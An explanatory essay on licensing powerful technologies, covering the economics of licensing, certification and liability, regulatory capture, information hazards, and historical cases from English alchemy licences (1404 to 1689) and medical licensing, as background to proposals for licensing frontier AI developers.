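# Licensing the developers of powerful technologies: historical cases and proposals for AI

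## What a licence is, and the other ways to hold a developer to account

A licence is a public authority's permission to do something that would otherwise be unlawful. The authority can attach conditions to it, suspend it or revoke it. Governments have required licences for driving, surgery and nuclear reactors, and at various times for printing books and practising alchemy. Since 2023, legislators, researchers and some AI companies have debated whether to require them for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Much of the debate is over whether one of the milder ways of holding developers to account for the risks they create would be enough.

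### Licences and their alternatives

A driving licence is an everyday example. An examiner tests the applicant, the authority may require the holder to wear glasses, and a court can disqualify a bad driver. Anyone who drives without a licence commits an offence, even if they drive well and cause no accident.

Registration is less demanding than licensing, because people must give an authority their name and details but don't need its approval to start. For example, the owner of a new café in England must register with the local council, and the council cannot refuse. The register gives the council a list of kitchens to inspect.

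Certification is a statement by a qualified body that a person or product meets a standard, but people may still practise and products may still be sold without it. Anyone in Britain may set up as an accountant, but only members of certain professional bodies may call themselves chartered. Clients can choose to pay less for an accountant without the title.

Product approval is permission to sell or release a particular product, which an authority gives after the maker submits test evidence. New prescription medicines need it. Disclosure is a duty to publish specified facts or give them to an authority. A biscuit maker must list its ingredients on the packet, for example, but doesn't need anyone to approve the recipe. In an audit, an outsider checks whether a company does what the law or its own published plan requires, as accounting firms do each year with the books of listed companies.

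Unlike all of these, liability applies only after harm has occurred. A driver who dents a parked car, for example, pays for the repair. Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2008) distinguishes two versions. Under strict liability, the injurer pays for any harm he causes. Under the more common negligence rule, he pays only if he took less care than the courts think he should have. Courts applying the negligence rule consider how carefully someone acted but seldom how much of the activity they undertook, so a careful firm can expand a dangerous business without paying for the extra accidents. This gap matters for anyone developing a new technology, and Shavell mentions research and development among the kinds of behaviour that a negligence standard has trouble covering.

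A document's name does not reliably show whether it is a licence. American pilots carry a "certificate", but flying without one is illegal, so in substance it is a licence.

### What a licence attaches to, and what makes it work

An authority can license six kinds of thing:

- a person, such as a surgeon
- a company, such as a bank
- a site, such as the ground on which a power station stands
- an activity, such as an experiment on human embryos
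- a product, such as a type of aircraft (product approval is a licence of this kind)
- a piece of information, such as a book that a censor must read before the printer may sell it

Most heavily regulated industries combine licences for several different things. In aviation the pilot, the airline and the design of the aircraft each need separate permission, because each can fail while the others are sound. In AI, a licence could cover the researcher, the developer, the data centre, the training of a large model, the finished model, the file of trained parameters, or the paper that explains how to produce that file. Proposals for "AI licensing" can differ a good deal in which of these they would license.

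Any working licensing regime needs a boundary that determines who must apply. Driving a motor vehicle requires a licence, for example, but riding a bicycle does not. In AI law the boundary is often a compute threshold, which applies the rule to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, commonly 10^26 operations. The regime also needs a standard that applicants can pass or fail, and an examiner competent to judge whether they meet it. It needs monitoring, since someone who drove well on the day of the test may not do so ten years later. It also needs penalties for operating without a licence and for breaking its conditions, the heaviest of which is usually loss of the licence. A weak examiner or a lack of monitoring removes most of the protection even when the paperwork is still done, so the wording of a licensing statute reveals little about its effect.

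### Two reasons for requiring permission

Economists give two main justifications for licensing, and they support rather different remedies.

One reason for licensing is that buyers cannot judge what they are buying. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, illustrated this with used cars. In a dollar version of his example, cars are worth anything from 0 to 2,000 dollars to their owners, spread evenly, and each is worth 50 percent more to a potential buyer. Every car should therefore be sold, but only the owners can tell the cars apart, so all must sell at one price. At 1,000 dollars, only owners whose cars are worth 1,000 or less to them will sell. Those cars are worth an average of 500 to their owners and 750 to buyers, so no buyer will pay 1,000. A lower price drives out the better cars that remain, and the average car on offer is again worth less to buyers than the price. This happens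 at every price, so no cars sell. Akerlof listed the licensing of doctors, lawyers and barbers among the institutions that counteract the problem, alongside guarantees, brand names and restaurant chains.

Hayne Leland, in *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979), treated licensing as a minimum quality below which nobody may sell. He found that such a floor raises welfare in a number of markets, though it is generally not the ideal solution. Michael Metzger of the US Federal Trade Commission later reworked the analysis. He agreed that lemons markets generally arise where buyers are poorly informed, but concluded that a minimum standard may or may not help, so a lemons problem alone is not enough to show that licensing is justified. Leland seems to have accepted much of this. According to a summary by the blog Healthcare Economist, he acknowledged that certification would probably do better than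 a licence even where a licence does some good. Certification gives buyers the missing information and still lets them choose the cheap option.

A more radical objection comes from the economist Jonathan Berk, whose research Stanford GSB (2018) described. Berk argues that prices in a market with charlatans are already lower because the charlatans are there, and that standards which force them out reduce competition and raise prices. In his analysis even public information about the quality of practitioners leaves consumers worse off. This presumably depends on customers having a fair idea of how common charlatans are, which is more plausible for financial advisers than for a technology a few years old. (The evidence on what occupational licences have done in practice belongs with the history of medicine.)

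The other justification for licensing is that people other than the buyer can get hurt. A bad barber harms only the customer who chose him, but a badly run reactor endangers everyone who lives downwind. A label or certificate doesn't help them, because they aren't buying anything from the operator. Economists call this kind of harm an externality. It makes a much stronger case for a licence than the lemons problem does, since the customer and the seller may both be well informed and content with a deal that endangers others. Certification or disclosure is a serious alternative to an AI licensing proposal that is meant to protect users from poor products, but if the proposal is meant to prevent catastrophes that would harm strangers, the main alternative is lawsuits.

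### Rules beforehand or lawsuits afterwards

If injurers always had to pay for the harm they caused, they would have a strong incentive to prevent it, and the state could let them choose their own precautions. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) identifies four considerations that determine when liability is enough and when rules set in advance are better.

The first factor is knowledge. If firms understand the risks of their work better than officials do, liability has the advantage because it leaves the decision to the firms. The second is whether the injurer could pay. Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof when its assets fall short of the harm it might do. The third is whether anyone would sue, which is doubtful when an injury is hard to trace or the loss is spread thinly over many people. The last is administrative cost. Inspectors have to be paid even in years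 when nothing goes wrong, while the courts are needed only after something has. But lawsuits are expensive. Shavell's later survey cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim.

He put the second and third considerations into a formula in a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). Let x be what a firm spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, and h the harm an accident would do. Society is best served when the firm minimises

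x + p(x) · h

But a firm with assets y, whose victims sue with probability q, can lose no more than it owns, and loses that only if someone sues. It therefore minimises

x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)

where min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. The two agree only when q is 1 and the assets cover the harm.

A hypothetical case shows how far a firm's expected loss can fall below the harm it risks causing. A firm with 10 billion dollars of assets runs a 1% risk of causing 1 trillion dollars of harm, and a precaution costing 2 billion would halve that risk. The expected harm is 10 billion dollars, so the precaution would save society 5 billion, more than it costs. But the firm can lose at most 10 billion, so its expected loss is 100 million and the precaution would save it only 50 million. A firm that weighs only its own money will not spend 2 billion to save 50 million. If victims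 were only half as likely to sue, it would save 25 million. Larger damages would change nothing, because the firm has no more to pay. It would need assets of 400 billion dollars before the threat of a lawsuit made the precaution worth buying. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that such a firm also won't voluntarily insure against a liability it is, in effect, immune to. This is why some proposals would make insurance compulsory.

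If an authority instead makes the precaution a condition of a licence, a firm that skips it saves 2 billion dollars but loses the right to run a 10-billion-dollar business if inspectors find out. Complying is then the better financial choice whenever the chance of detection exceeds one in five. The firm still has only 10 billion dollars to lose, but it can now be penalised in any year for skipping the precaution, rather than only after a disaster that happens one time in a hundred. This assumes that the authority would close a 10-billion-dollar company that had not yet hurt anyone.

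It also assumes that the authority knows the precaution works, which is the weakest part of the case for rules. In Shavell's model, the regulator cannot tell how dangerous each firm is and has to set one standard for all of them. The best it can do is require the level of care that suits the average firm, which is too strict for the safer firms and too lax for the most dangerous. He therefore found that it is often best to combine a moderate standard for everyone with liability that pushes the riskier firms to take more care. Liability adds nothing to the standard only when firms' assets are so small, or lawsuits so unlikely, that no firm takes more care than the standard requires. The firm in the example is probably in that position, since it behaves as if the most damage it could do were a hundredth of the true figure.

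For very rare disasters, the theory can support either lawsuits or regulation. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts*, a chapter from the National Academies Press, favours lawsuits for very unlikely events, because writing and enforcing rules against them is wasteful, and favours regulation where the companies are too poor to pay. A catastrophe from a new technology could easily meet both descriptions. The companies' inability to pay ought to weigh more, since a cheap legal process does little good if it recovers one per cent of the loss. The knowledge problem is harder to dismiss. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes that regulators approve frontier AI models before release, argues that the possible harms of AI are too unpredictable for liability to make developers take proper account of them. That may well be right, but officials writing a safety standard face the same unpredictability,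 usually with less access to the models.

### Capture

The long-standing objection to licensing is that the licence holders end up controlling it. Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, argued that the state's power to prohibit and compel is a potential resource for every industry, and that regulation of an industry is as a rule "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". This idea is now called regulatory capture: a regulator comes to serve the interests of those it regulates, often by keeping their competitors out. Carrigan and Coglianese note in a chapter on the article that Stigler never used the phrase in it.

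ProMarket (2021) traces the mechanism to the costs of organising, and it does not require bribery. A few producers with a lot at stake can lobby, pay for campaigns and offer jobs to retiring politicians, while millions of consumers, who each lose a little, stay ignorant and unorganised. Leland reached a compatible result from theory alone, finding that a profession that sets its own entry standard is likely to set it too high, because each extra requirement reduces competition and raises the prices existing members can charge.

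How widely this theory applies is disputed. Sam Peltzman, an economist of the same Chicago school, accepts that it fits Stigler's own examples, trucking and occupational licensing. But Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports that he sees the health, safety and environmental regulation that was spreading when Stigler wrote as a problem for it. The blog adds that capture seems more likely where government sets prices and the conditions of entry. A licence to develop AI would belong to both kinds of regulation, because it would control entry for the sake of safety. Capture could make its standards too expensive for newcomers to meet, too weak to constrain incumbents, or both.

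### Dangerous knowledge

Licensing works best on things that are scarce and stay in one place. An inspector can count reactors, and a surgeon who loses their licence also loses access to the operating theatre. Dangerous knowledge, meaning information or skill that enables someone to do serious harm to others, is neither scarce nor fixed in place. One person can share it with a thousand others almost for free and still have it. Withdrawing a licence to publish accomplishes nothing once the text is out. Control therefore has to come before publication, a practice lawyers call prior restraint, and a single failure can be permanent. The same is true of a trained AI model once its developer has released its parameters for anyone to download.

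*Information Hazards* (2011), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, introduced the usual terms for this subject. An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The information can be detailed data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus, or just an idea, such as the thought that a chain reaction might make a bomb. The idea alone is enough to start a capable person working out the rest. Bostrom also described attention hazards, in which the danger comes from drawing attention to facts that are already available. Clumsy suppression does this, because an adversary who notices the effort to hide something learns that it is worth having.

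This makes a licensing rule harder to write than a driving test. People can obey a rule only if they know what it covers, but a precise list of forbidden topics would show anyone with bad intentions what to look for. A vague rule reveals less, but honest researchers cannot tell when they have broken it, and officials gain wide discretion over what others may say. Someone must also read the dangerous material to decide whether to allow it, and each additional reader could leak it.

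## Alchemy in England, 1404 to 1689

Alchemy was the art of turning imperfect substances into perfect ones. Its best-known aim was to make gold and silver out of cheaper metals, though alchemists also hoped to make medicines. It reached western Europe in the twelfth century through translations from Arabic, and by the fifteenth people at almost every level of society were interested in it, as the historian Jennifer Rampling explained in History of Philosophy's *Jennifer Rampling on Renaissance Alchemy*. From 1404 to 1689, English law made it a felony to make gold or silver by alchemy, but several monarchs licensed a few people to practise it.

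Alchemists themselves thought their knowledge was dangerous. Much of their rhetoric, Rampling told the University of Cambridge, concerns a secret "too dangerous to fall into the hands of the ignorant or rapacious". They therefore wrote in code, with names such as "the green lion" for their ingredients. The code also confused honest readers. George Ripley, a fifteenth-century alchemist, called the main ingredient in his recipes Sericon. It was probably a mixture of lead and copper compounds, but many later readers took it to be antimony. Parliament's ban covered the practice of alchemy but not books about it.

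### The Act Against Multipliers

Parliament passed the Act, *5 Henry 4 c.4*, in January 1404, under Henry IV. (Some collections date it 1403 because the English year then began on 25 March.) The one-sentence statute made it a felony to "multiply gold or silver" or to "use the craft of multiplication". People could hang and forfeit their goods for a felony.

Rampling explains that multiplying gold meant increasing a small amount of real gold by alloying it with other metals. For example, melting ten ounces of gold with ten ounces of copper produces twenty ounces of metal that might pass for gold. If the Mint bought it as pure gold and struck coins from it, the whole currency would lose value.

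The Act does not state its purpose, so modern writers have had to infer the motives for it. Rampling attributes it to fear of debased coin. Koladis, in *Alchemy and The Act Against Multipliers*, written for the Law Library of Congress, likewise emphasises counterfeiting. Gramling (2015), in *Benchmarks*, adds that Henry had seized the throne in 1399 and faced one plot after another, and that alchemists' riches might have devalued the official currency or paid for his enemies' campaigns. This second fear assumes that alchemy could produce real gold, whereas the fear of counterfeiting assumes that it could not.

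When Parliament banned alchemical gold-making, it had reason, given what it knew, to worry whether or not alchemists could make real gold. Imitation gold existed. Sixteenth-century recipe books contain dozens of methods for turning a white metal such as silver yellow, mostly for vessels and jewellery, and a dishonest seller could have used the same skills to cheat the Mint. Gold is an element, and no medieval furnace could make it out of lead, but real transmutation seemed possible to well-informed people at the time. Runstedler (2018) describes how Robert Grosseteste, a thirteenth-century bishop of Lincoln, thought that experiment could bring alchemical gold up to the quality of mined gold.

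Pope John XXII had already treated alchemy as fraud in 1317, in a decretal (a papal ruling with the force of church law) that opens with the complaint that alchemists promise riches they do not produce. People who had made false gold or silver had to pay an equal amount of the real metal to the public treasury, for the benefit of the poor, and clergy who took part lost their church livings. The fine grew with the quantity of false metal, whereas the English Act made it a felony to multiply even a single ounce.

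### Henry VI's licences

The 1404 Act did not provide for licences, but Henry VI began to grant them in the 1440s, using letters patent (open letters under the royal seal) to exempt named people from the ban.

According to the historian Wendy Turner, the first licence went to John Cobbe, a London haberdasher and tailor who had sat in Parliament. Cobbe was already practising alchemy, and his neighbours were complaining about an "unlawful art". He asked the king for permission to turn imperfect metals into perfect gold or silver. Many of those who followed him were prominent merchants. Turner's paper at the International Medieval Congress session *Gold Made Easy* (2011) was about the mayors, merchants, mercers "and a fishmonger" who practised alchemy in London between 1444 and 1461.

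In the spring of 1446 two Lancashire knights, Sir Edmund de Trafford and Sir Thomas Ashton, obtained a licence to experiment on base metals. The licence forbade the king's subjects to harass them, according to The Wars of the Roses' *Licence to perform Alchemy*. Such a licence protected its holders from their neighbours as well as from the law. According to local legend, the two men sent Henry VI gold they had made.

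How the king chose among applicants is unclear. In 1456 twelve people, including important churchmen, academics and courtiers, petitioned for permission, and Henry licensed only three of them: John Fauceby, John Kirkeby and John Rayny. Billings (2015), in *Alchemy and the Laboratory*, describes the petition, which survives in an Oxford museum, and can give no reason for the choice. The licence argued for alchemy largely on medical grounds. It told of an elixir that ancient philosophers had called the "Empress of medicines", which would easily cure all curable infirmities. (This was a cautious promise, since it left out the incurable ones.)

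In March 1457 Henry appointed ten men to investigate and report on the philosopher's stone, which was supposed to turn base metals into gold. A Bodleian Library catalogue entry on the Alchemy Website names an Austin friar, a Cambridge Dominican, the queen's physician and the master of a London college among them. Turner describes a 1457 commission, possibly a separate one, that included two bishops and four abbots. She reports that Henry relied on churchmen because he thought priests, who could already turn bread and wine into the body and blood of Christ, had the best chance of turning base metal into gold. His government was also looking into how much revenue alchemy might bring in.

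There is good evidence that the Crown hoped to profit from the alchemy it licensed. Henry was losing the Hundred Years' War, borrowing from Londoners and increasingly failing to repay them. Turner, Gramling and Koladis all connect the licences with his need for money. Henry had a conflict of interest, because he was responsible for keeping false metal out of the coinage but was desperate for gold, which gave him a motive to believe applicants. This was not capture in Stigler's sense, since the alchemists did not control him. None of the three writers reports that a licensed alchemist ever damaged the currency, so the conflict may have led only to wasted effort.

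### Tudor applicants and the question of enforcement

Edward IV continued the royal patronage of alchemists. A century later Elizabeth I received many requests for permission to practise, some addressed to her chief minister, William Cecil. Rampling told History of Philosophy that applicants had to convince the queen they were good at alchemy without admitting that they had done any. Typically they claimed to have reached a certain point and then stopped, for fear of breaking the law. They also called themselves philosophers rather than alchemists, and offered their ability to decipher the old books as proof of skill. They had no equivalent of a learner driver's provisional licence, so those with the most to show had presumably broken the law.

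In a letter to Elizabeth, Thomas Charnock offered to work under supervision as a voluntary prisoner in the Tower of London, where he would have the solitude to make the philosopher's stone for her, according to Alchemy Website's *Charnock alchemical letter*. He assured her that her grandfather Henry VII had once owned the stone. The letter stayed among Cecil's papers. Cecil may never have passed it on, since he was then supporting a rival, Alneto, who had promised to make gold for the state. Some of the projects the Crown funded produced promising assays at first, but Rampling says none ended happily for the alchemist or the investors.

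There is little evidence that the courts punished anyone simply for multiplying. Neither Gramling nor Koladis names a person convicted under the Act. Ellis's *Alchemists In Chelmsford* quotes Rampling's book *The Experimental Fire* on William Morton, a Newcastle wool trader who set up an illegal furnace at Hatfield priory in Essex in 1415. Morton worked with the priory's former head, and he and his partners used the priory as a base for seeking patrons. They would probably have been more discreet if they had seriously expected to be arrested.

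The Crown did act against related offences. The authorities hanged an apothecary, John Hexham, for coining false money, and a London inquisition listed his goods in April 1415, according to *The Inventory of John Hexham, a Fifteenth Century Apothecary*. In 1447 Henry VI ordered the arrest of swindlers who took cash and jewels from "simple persons" by pretending that they could multiply gold and silver. His officers were to bring them and their equipment before the king and council, possibly so that Henry could see whether the equipment worked.

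Tudor officials arrested a number of practising alchemists for conjuring, which meant summoning spirits. One of them, William Bloomfield, petitioned Henry VIII from prison, arguing that his strange books and diagrams dealt with alchemy, a science based entirely on nature. This defence meant claiming to practise an art that was itself a felony without a licence. Bloomfield also implied that he might make the Crown rich if he were freed. Rampling says that everyone who used this defence seems to have gone free. Men facing prison would hardly have chosen it if the Crown had been enforcing the 1404 Act vigorously, though the shortage of known convictions does not prove that there were none.

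### The repeal of 1689

Parliament repealed the ban in an Act that received royal assent on 20 August 1689 (Grub Street Project, *An Act to repeal the statute made in the fifth year*). The Act is officially dated 1688 because the parliamentary session had begun before 25 March. Its preamble, in British History Online's *William and Mary, 1688*, describes people highly skilled at refining metals and extracting gold and silver from ores who "dare not exercise their said Skill" in England for fear of the old statute, and who were practising abroad instead, to the country's loss.

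The fear is understandable, because a refiner who extracts silver from lead ore ends with more visible silver than he started with, and the 1404 Act did not define multiplication in a way that clearly excluded him. Parliament itself, rather than later historians, made the claim that the ban caught useful metallurgy. The preamble is weak evidence of how much it caught, since its drafters were justifying a repeal and named no refiner who had left and no prosecution that had frightened him. Still, even an unenforced felony could deter someone from investing in a large, conspicuous smelting works, while an alchemist with a small furnace could hope to escape notice.

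The chemist Robert Boyle lobbied for the repeal and, according to Gramling, argued that the Act was impeding important research. He also had a personal interest, because he believed that base metals could become gold. According to Distillations, the historian Lawrence Principe showed from Boyle's manuscripts and letters that he searched hard for the method. After Boyle's death, John Locke helped to inspect his papers and in July 1692 sent Isaac Newton copies of two alchemical recipes from them, according to the Newton Project's *Catalogue Entry*. Newton replied a week later, crediting Boyle with procuring the repeal and supposing that he had done it for the sake of a recipe for gold. Newton, also an alchemist, was guessing, but his guess fits what Boyle is known to have believed. Both refiners and people trying to make gold stood to gain from the repeal, but the preamble mentions only the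 refiners.

Parliament attached the condition that all gold and silver extracted by these arts had to go to the Mint in the Tower of London, which would pay its full value according to an assay, and could be used only for "the Increase of Moneys". The new rule controlled the product instead of the activity, and it dealt with both dangers that modern writers think Henry IV had in mind. A seller of false gold would gain nothing, because the Mint paid only for what the assay found. Any real gold would become English coin instead of paying an enemy's soldiers. No official had to judge whether an applicant was a competent alchemist, or whether alchemy worked. The Act's weakness was enforcement, since it set no penalty for selling the metal elsewhere and appointed nobody to check.

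The old licences could hardly have continued in any case, because the Bill of Rights, which became law in December 1689, ended the Crown's power to exempt people from a statute unless the statute itself allowed it. There was still interest in them as late as March 1677, when someone obtained certified copies of the grants of 1446 and 1456 and of the commission of 1457.

The repealing Act also helped mine owners. Gold and silver mines belonged to the Crown, which could also claim a copper or lead mine if its ore contained either metal. An owner who found silver in his lead therefore risked losing control of the mine, which discouraged owners from looking for it. Parliament provided that no copper, tin, iron or lead mine would in future count as a royal mine because its ore contained gold or silver, and this ended the exclusive rights of two chartered mining companies. That clause is the only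 part of the *Royal Mines Act 1688* still in force.

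## The licensing of physicians

Frederick II, Holy Roman Emperor and king of Sicily, set a test for physicians two centuries before Henry VI licensed alchemists without one. Frederick's law had the main parts of a modern medical licence: a course of study, an examination, a supervised year and a penalty for practising without permission. England took far longer to build a system that worked, partly because the people it put in charge of licensing profited from refusing licences.

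### Frederick II and the examination at Salerno

According to the database Sciència.cat, Frederick issued the core of his law code at Melfi in 1231 and kept adding to it, so some of the medical rules may be later. Walsh's *Medieval Medicine* includes a translation of them. A future physician spent three years on logic, which then included most of the liberal arts, and five on medicine and surgery. He sat a public examination at Salerno, where a professor and a royal official both had to certify his knowledge and character. He took the certificate to the king, or the king's deputy, for his licence. He also had to work for a full year under an experienced physician. Anyone who practised without a licence faced a year in prison and the loss of his goods.

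The licence required a physician to swear that he would advise the poor for free and report any apothecary who sold weak drugs. He could charge a patient in his own town no more than half a tarrenus, a small gold coin, for a day's visits. He could not own an apothecary's shop or do business with an apothecary, which removed the temptation to prescribe whatever earned him a commission. Two sworn inspectors in each province supervised the making of medicines, and an inspector who let a fraud through faced the death penalty. It is hard to tell from the text of the law how often Frederick's officers enforced these rules.

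### Bishops, physicians and herbalists

In England, the Church did the licensing at first. Parliament's Act of 1512 (sometimes dated 1511, under the old calendar) barred anyone from practising medicine or surgery within seven miles of London without the approval of the Bishop of London, who was helped by expert examiners. Other bishops did the same in their own dioceses. Anyone who practised without approval could be fined £5 for each month they did so. Roberts, in *The Personnel and Practice of Medicine in Tudor and Stuart England*, calls the scheme badly thought out. The Barber-Surgeons' guild already examined London surgeons under a charter of 1462, and it had the king confirm that charter on the day the Act passed. London surgeons therefore had two licensing authorities, and incompetent surgeons could escape the guild's discipline by buying a letter from the bishop's officers, who were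 laxer.

Between April 1516 and June 1517, only one of seven prosecutions for unlicensed medicine ended in conviction. Defendants argued that a general knowledge of herbs did not amount to practising medicine. One of them, Richard Alison, pointed out that the Act did not cover syphilis, a new disease whose treatments belonged neither to medicine nor to surgery as the physicians defined them.

In 1518 Henry VIII allowed six physicians, three of them his own, to set up a College of Physicians in London. Its president and four officers called Censors decided whom to admit, and the College could sue unlicensed practitioners and keep half of the £5 penalty. Parliament confirmed its powers in 1523. London then had about 60,000 people and at most a dozen such physicians, or one for every 5,000 inhabitants. Most Londoners could not have afforded a physician's fee. Roberts thinks the founders' motives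 were largely selfish, though he accepts that some of them sincerely wanted to stamp out magical cures, and that the government wanted a body of doctors it could call on during epidemics.

The surgeons overreached first, in 1542, when Thomas Gale, a leading member of their company, informed against two women who treated sore breasts and a brewer named Margetson who bathed people's eyes. Margetson turned out to be in royal employment. Parliament responded with an Act in 1543, the text of which appears in *The Herbalists (Quacks) Charter* (Borthwick, 2023). In it, Parliament accused the London surgeons of "minding only their own Lucres" and of harassing honest people who treated their poor neighbours for free. The Act allowed any subject who knew about herbs to treat outward sores and swellings, and to give drinks for fevers, bladder stones and painful urination.

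This describes capture more than four centuries before Stigler did. Parliament responded by exempting the cheap and common treatments from the monopoly, but the exemption lasted only ten years in London, where the physicians got it repealed in 1553. Patients may not have gained much from the repeal. Roberts reports that even physicians admitted that surgeons and apothecaries practising illegally often did better than doctors with university degrees. The College examined candidates on ancient authors such as Galen, and a candidate could know these authors thoroughly without being able to cure patients.

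### Dr Bonham's Case

Thomas Bonham had a medical degree from Cambridge and practised in London without the College's permission. In 1606 the Censors examined him, declared him incompetent, fined him £5 and told him to stop. He told them they had no authority over Cambridge doctors and that he would carry on. They imprisoned him for seven days, and he sued them for false imprisonment. In 1610 Coke and two fellow judges ruled for Bonham, and Coke reported the judgment in *Dr. Bonham's Case*.

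Much of the reasoning concerned two clauses in the College's charter. One set the £5 forfeiture for each month of unlicensed practice, and the other let the Censors fine and imprison physicians for treating patients badly. The Censors had used the second power against an offence that fell under the first clause. Coke thought the two should be kept separate because bad treatment harms the patient's body, which made it fair to punish the offender's body with imprisonment, whereas a man who practised well without permission had hurt nobody. Coke did not say that such a man should pay nothing, since Parliament had set the forfeiture.

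He also objected that the Censors judged the case, issued the summons and were a party to the dispute, because the College took half of the forfeiture. He wrote that no one should be a judge in his own cause. A rejected applicant who practised all year could owe £60, of which the College would keep £30. If the College frightened him away instead, its members had one less competitor. Because of these interests, nobody could safely rely on the Censors' opinion of Bonham's medicine, even though it may have been right.

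Coke added that the common law could void an Act of Parliament that was "against Common right and reason". James Otis relied on this passage in a Massachusetts court in 1761, according to the encyclopedia article *Bonham's Case*. The judgment is now better known for the passage than for its ruling on medicine.

Bonham joined the Barber-Surgeons and practised alongside surgeons, and the College left him alone. The College's monopoly collapsed in the Civil War. It later sued an apothecary, William Rose, to try to recover some control, but Rose won in the House of Lords in 1704. Roberts explains that by then Londoners depended on apothecaries because they were cheap and made house calls.

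### Protected titles and outright bans

Parliament tried something milder in the *Medical Act 1858*. Its stated purpose was to let people who needed medical help "distinguish qualified from unqualified Practitioners". The Act set up a General Council to publish an annual register of everyone with a recognised qualification. The Council could strike off a doctor who had committed a crime or whom it judged guilty of "infamous Conduct in any professional Respect". If a college's examinations were too easy, the General Council could report it to the Privy Council, a body of royal advisers, which could stop that college's graduates from registering.

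The *Medical Act, 1858* (Irish Statute Book) set up a system of certification that gave registered doctors some valuable privileges but still let anyone treat patients. Only registered doctors could sue for their fees, and section 36 reserved posts in the armed forces, prisons and many hospitals for them. Falsely claiming to be a registered doctor risked a fine of up to £20. In 1937 an MP asked the Minister of Health to repeal the old herbalists' Act because herbalists were citing it as their right to practise, which he thought defeated the purpose of the 1858 Act. The minister refused, pointing out that the 1858 Act did not prohibit unregistered people from practising (Hansard, 1937).

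The profession still had plenty of influence. Colleges, universities and similar bodies chose seventeen members of the General Council, and the Crown chose six. But the Council could offer doctors much less protection from competition than the old College could, because it could not stop unregistered people from practising. The Act also forbade it to strike anyone off the register for holding an unorthodox theory of medicine.

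American states went further than England, where unregistered practitioners could still treat patients as long as they did not pretend to be on the register. Many states had repealed their medical licensing laws before the Civil War, and from the 1870s they began to pass new ones that banned unlicensed practice. West Virginia required practitioners to hold a diploma from a reputable medical college, to have practised in the state for ten years, or to pass an examination by the state board of health. Frank Dent had practised since 1876 and held a diploma from a college in Cincinnati that taught "eclectic" medicine, a movement that favoured herbal remedies. The board did not accept the college as reputable, and a court fined him 50 dollars for continuing to practise. The US Supreme Court unanimously upheld the conviction in *Dent v. West Virginia* (1889). Justice Stephen Field reasoned that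 a state may demand qualifications to protect people from ignorance and incapacity, provided that they suit the profession and that applicants can attain them through reasonable study.

A ban also gives whoever approves the colleges power over the whole profession. Abraham Flexner, an educator without medical training, surveyed 155 medical schools in the United States and Canada for the Carnegie Foundation and published his report, *Medical Education in the United States and Canada*, in 1910. He found that many were businesses funded by students' fees, with hardly any laboratories or access to a hospital, and he wanted to reduce the number of American schools to 31. The United States had about 160 medical schools in 1906, 131 in 1910 and 85 in 1920. The decline began before Flexner's report, as the American Medical Association was already inspecting schools and state boards were raising their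 requirements. His report helped determine which kind of school survived. The survivors were mostly attached to universities, with longer courses, stricter entry requirements and higher costs. Five of the seven medical schools for Black students closed, when most of the others would not admit them.

### What occupational licences do

The best evidence that licensing can save lives comes from midwifery. American states and cities began to license midwives at different times between 1900 and 1940. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Mark Anderson, Ryan Brown, Kerwin Charles and colleagues, 2020) compared changes in mothers' deaths in places that had just introduced a requirement with changes in places that had not. Licensing reduced maternal mortality by roughly 7 percent, which at the death rates of the period is somewhere near one mother saved for every 2,000 births. Licensing midwives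 may have done more good than licensing physicians did in Tudor times because by 1900 there were practices known to work that midwives could be taught, such as washing their hands.

For most occupations, the evidence on licensing is about pay and prices. For *Analyzing the Extent and Influence of Occupational Licensing on the Labor Market* (2013), Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger commissioned a national survey in which 29 percent of workers said they needed a government licence. Licensed workers earned about 18 percent more than similar unlicensed workers, while government certification had a much smaller effect. Some of the 18 percent gap probably reflects differences in ability that a survey cannot measure. But licensing excludes competitors and certification does not, so the larger effect of licensing is what one would expect if that exclusion accounts for a good part of the gap.

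Higher pay would not be an objection to licensing if customers got better work for it. Morris Kleiner and Evan Soltas (2023), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, tested this by comparing the same occupations in states that license them and states that don't. Customers valued licensed work more, enough to offset about 80 percent of the increase in price. But licensing also made workers spend time and money on training, and their higher wages covered only about 60 percent of that cost. Overall, licensing reduced the value that workers and customers together got from an occupation by about 12 percent, and workers bore 70 percent of the loss. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of capture theory, in which licensed workers always gain, although those who qualified before the rules tightened may well have done better than those who qualified later.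 The study's method cannot be applied to doctors, because every state licenses them.

Supervision of licensed physicians varies much more between states than entry requirements do. In *Variations by state in physician disciplinary actions by US medical licensure boards*, John Harris and Elena Byhoff (2017) used a national database covering 2010 to 2014. They found that the yearly rate of disciplinary action ranged from about two to about eight per thousand physicians, depending on the state. Physicians' conduct is unlikely to differ fourfold between states, so much of the difference must come from how the boards discipline them.

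### Friedman and the case for abolition

Milton Friedman, the Chicago economist, argued in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) that governments should stop licensing doctors and that certification would be enough. In his account, the American Medical Association controlled the number of doctors by influencing which medical schools the state boards would accept. He argued that having fewer doctors raised fees, and that patients who could not pay them went without care or turned to someone worse. He also thought that a single approved way of practising discouraged experiments, such as large medical firms that would hire staff with various levels of training and whose reputation would depend on the results.

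Kenneth Arrow, in *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care* (1963), saw more purpose in strict entry rules than Friedman did. Patients cannot try out an operation beforehand, and often cannot tell afterwards whether the doctor cured them or they would have recovered anyway. They therefore have to rely on trust, and entry rules give them some reason for it. A certificate is also of little use to a patient who arrives unconscious and cannot choose a doctor. The midwifery results count against Friedman too, since he doubted that licensing improved care at all. They are weaker evidence against his preference for certification, because the study compared licensing with no licensing and included no certified midwives. Britain had used something close to his preferred system for a century, but it differed from America in too many other ways for a comparison of death rates to settle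 much.

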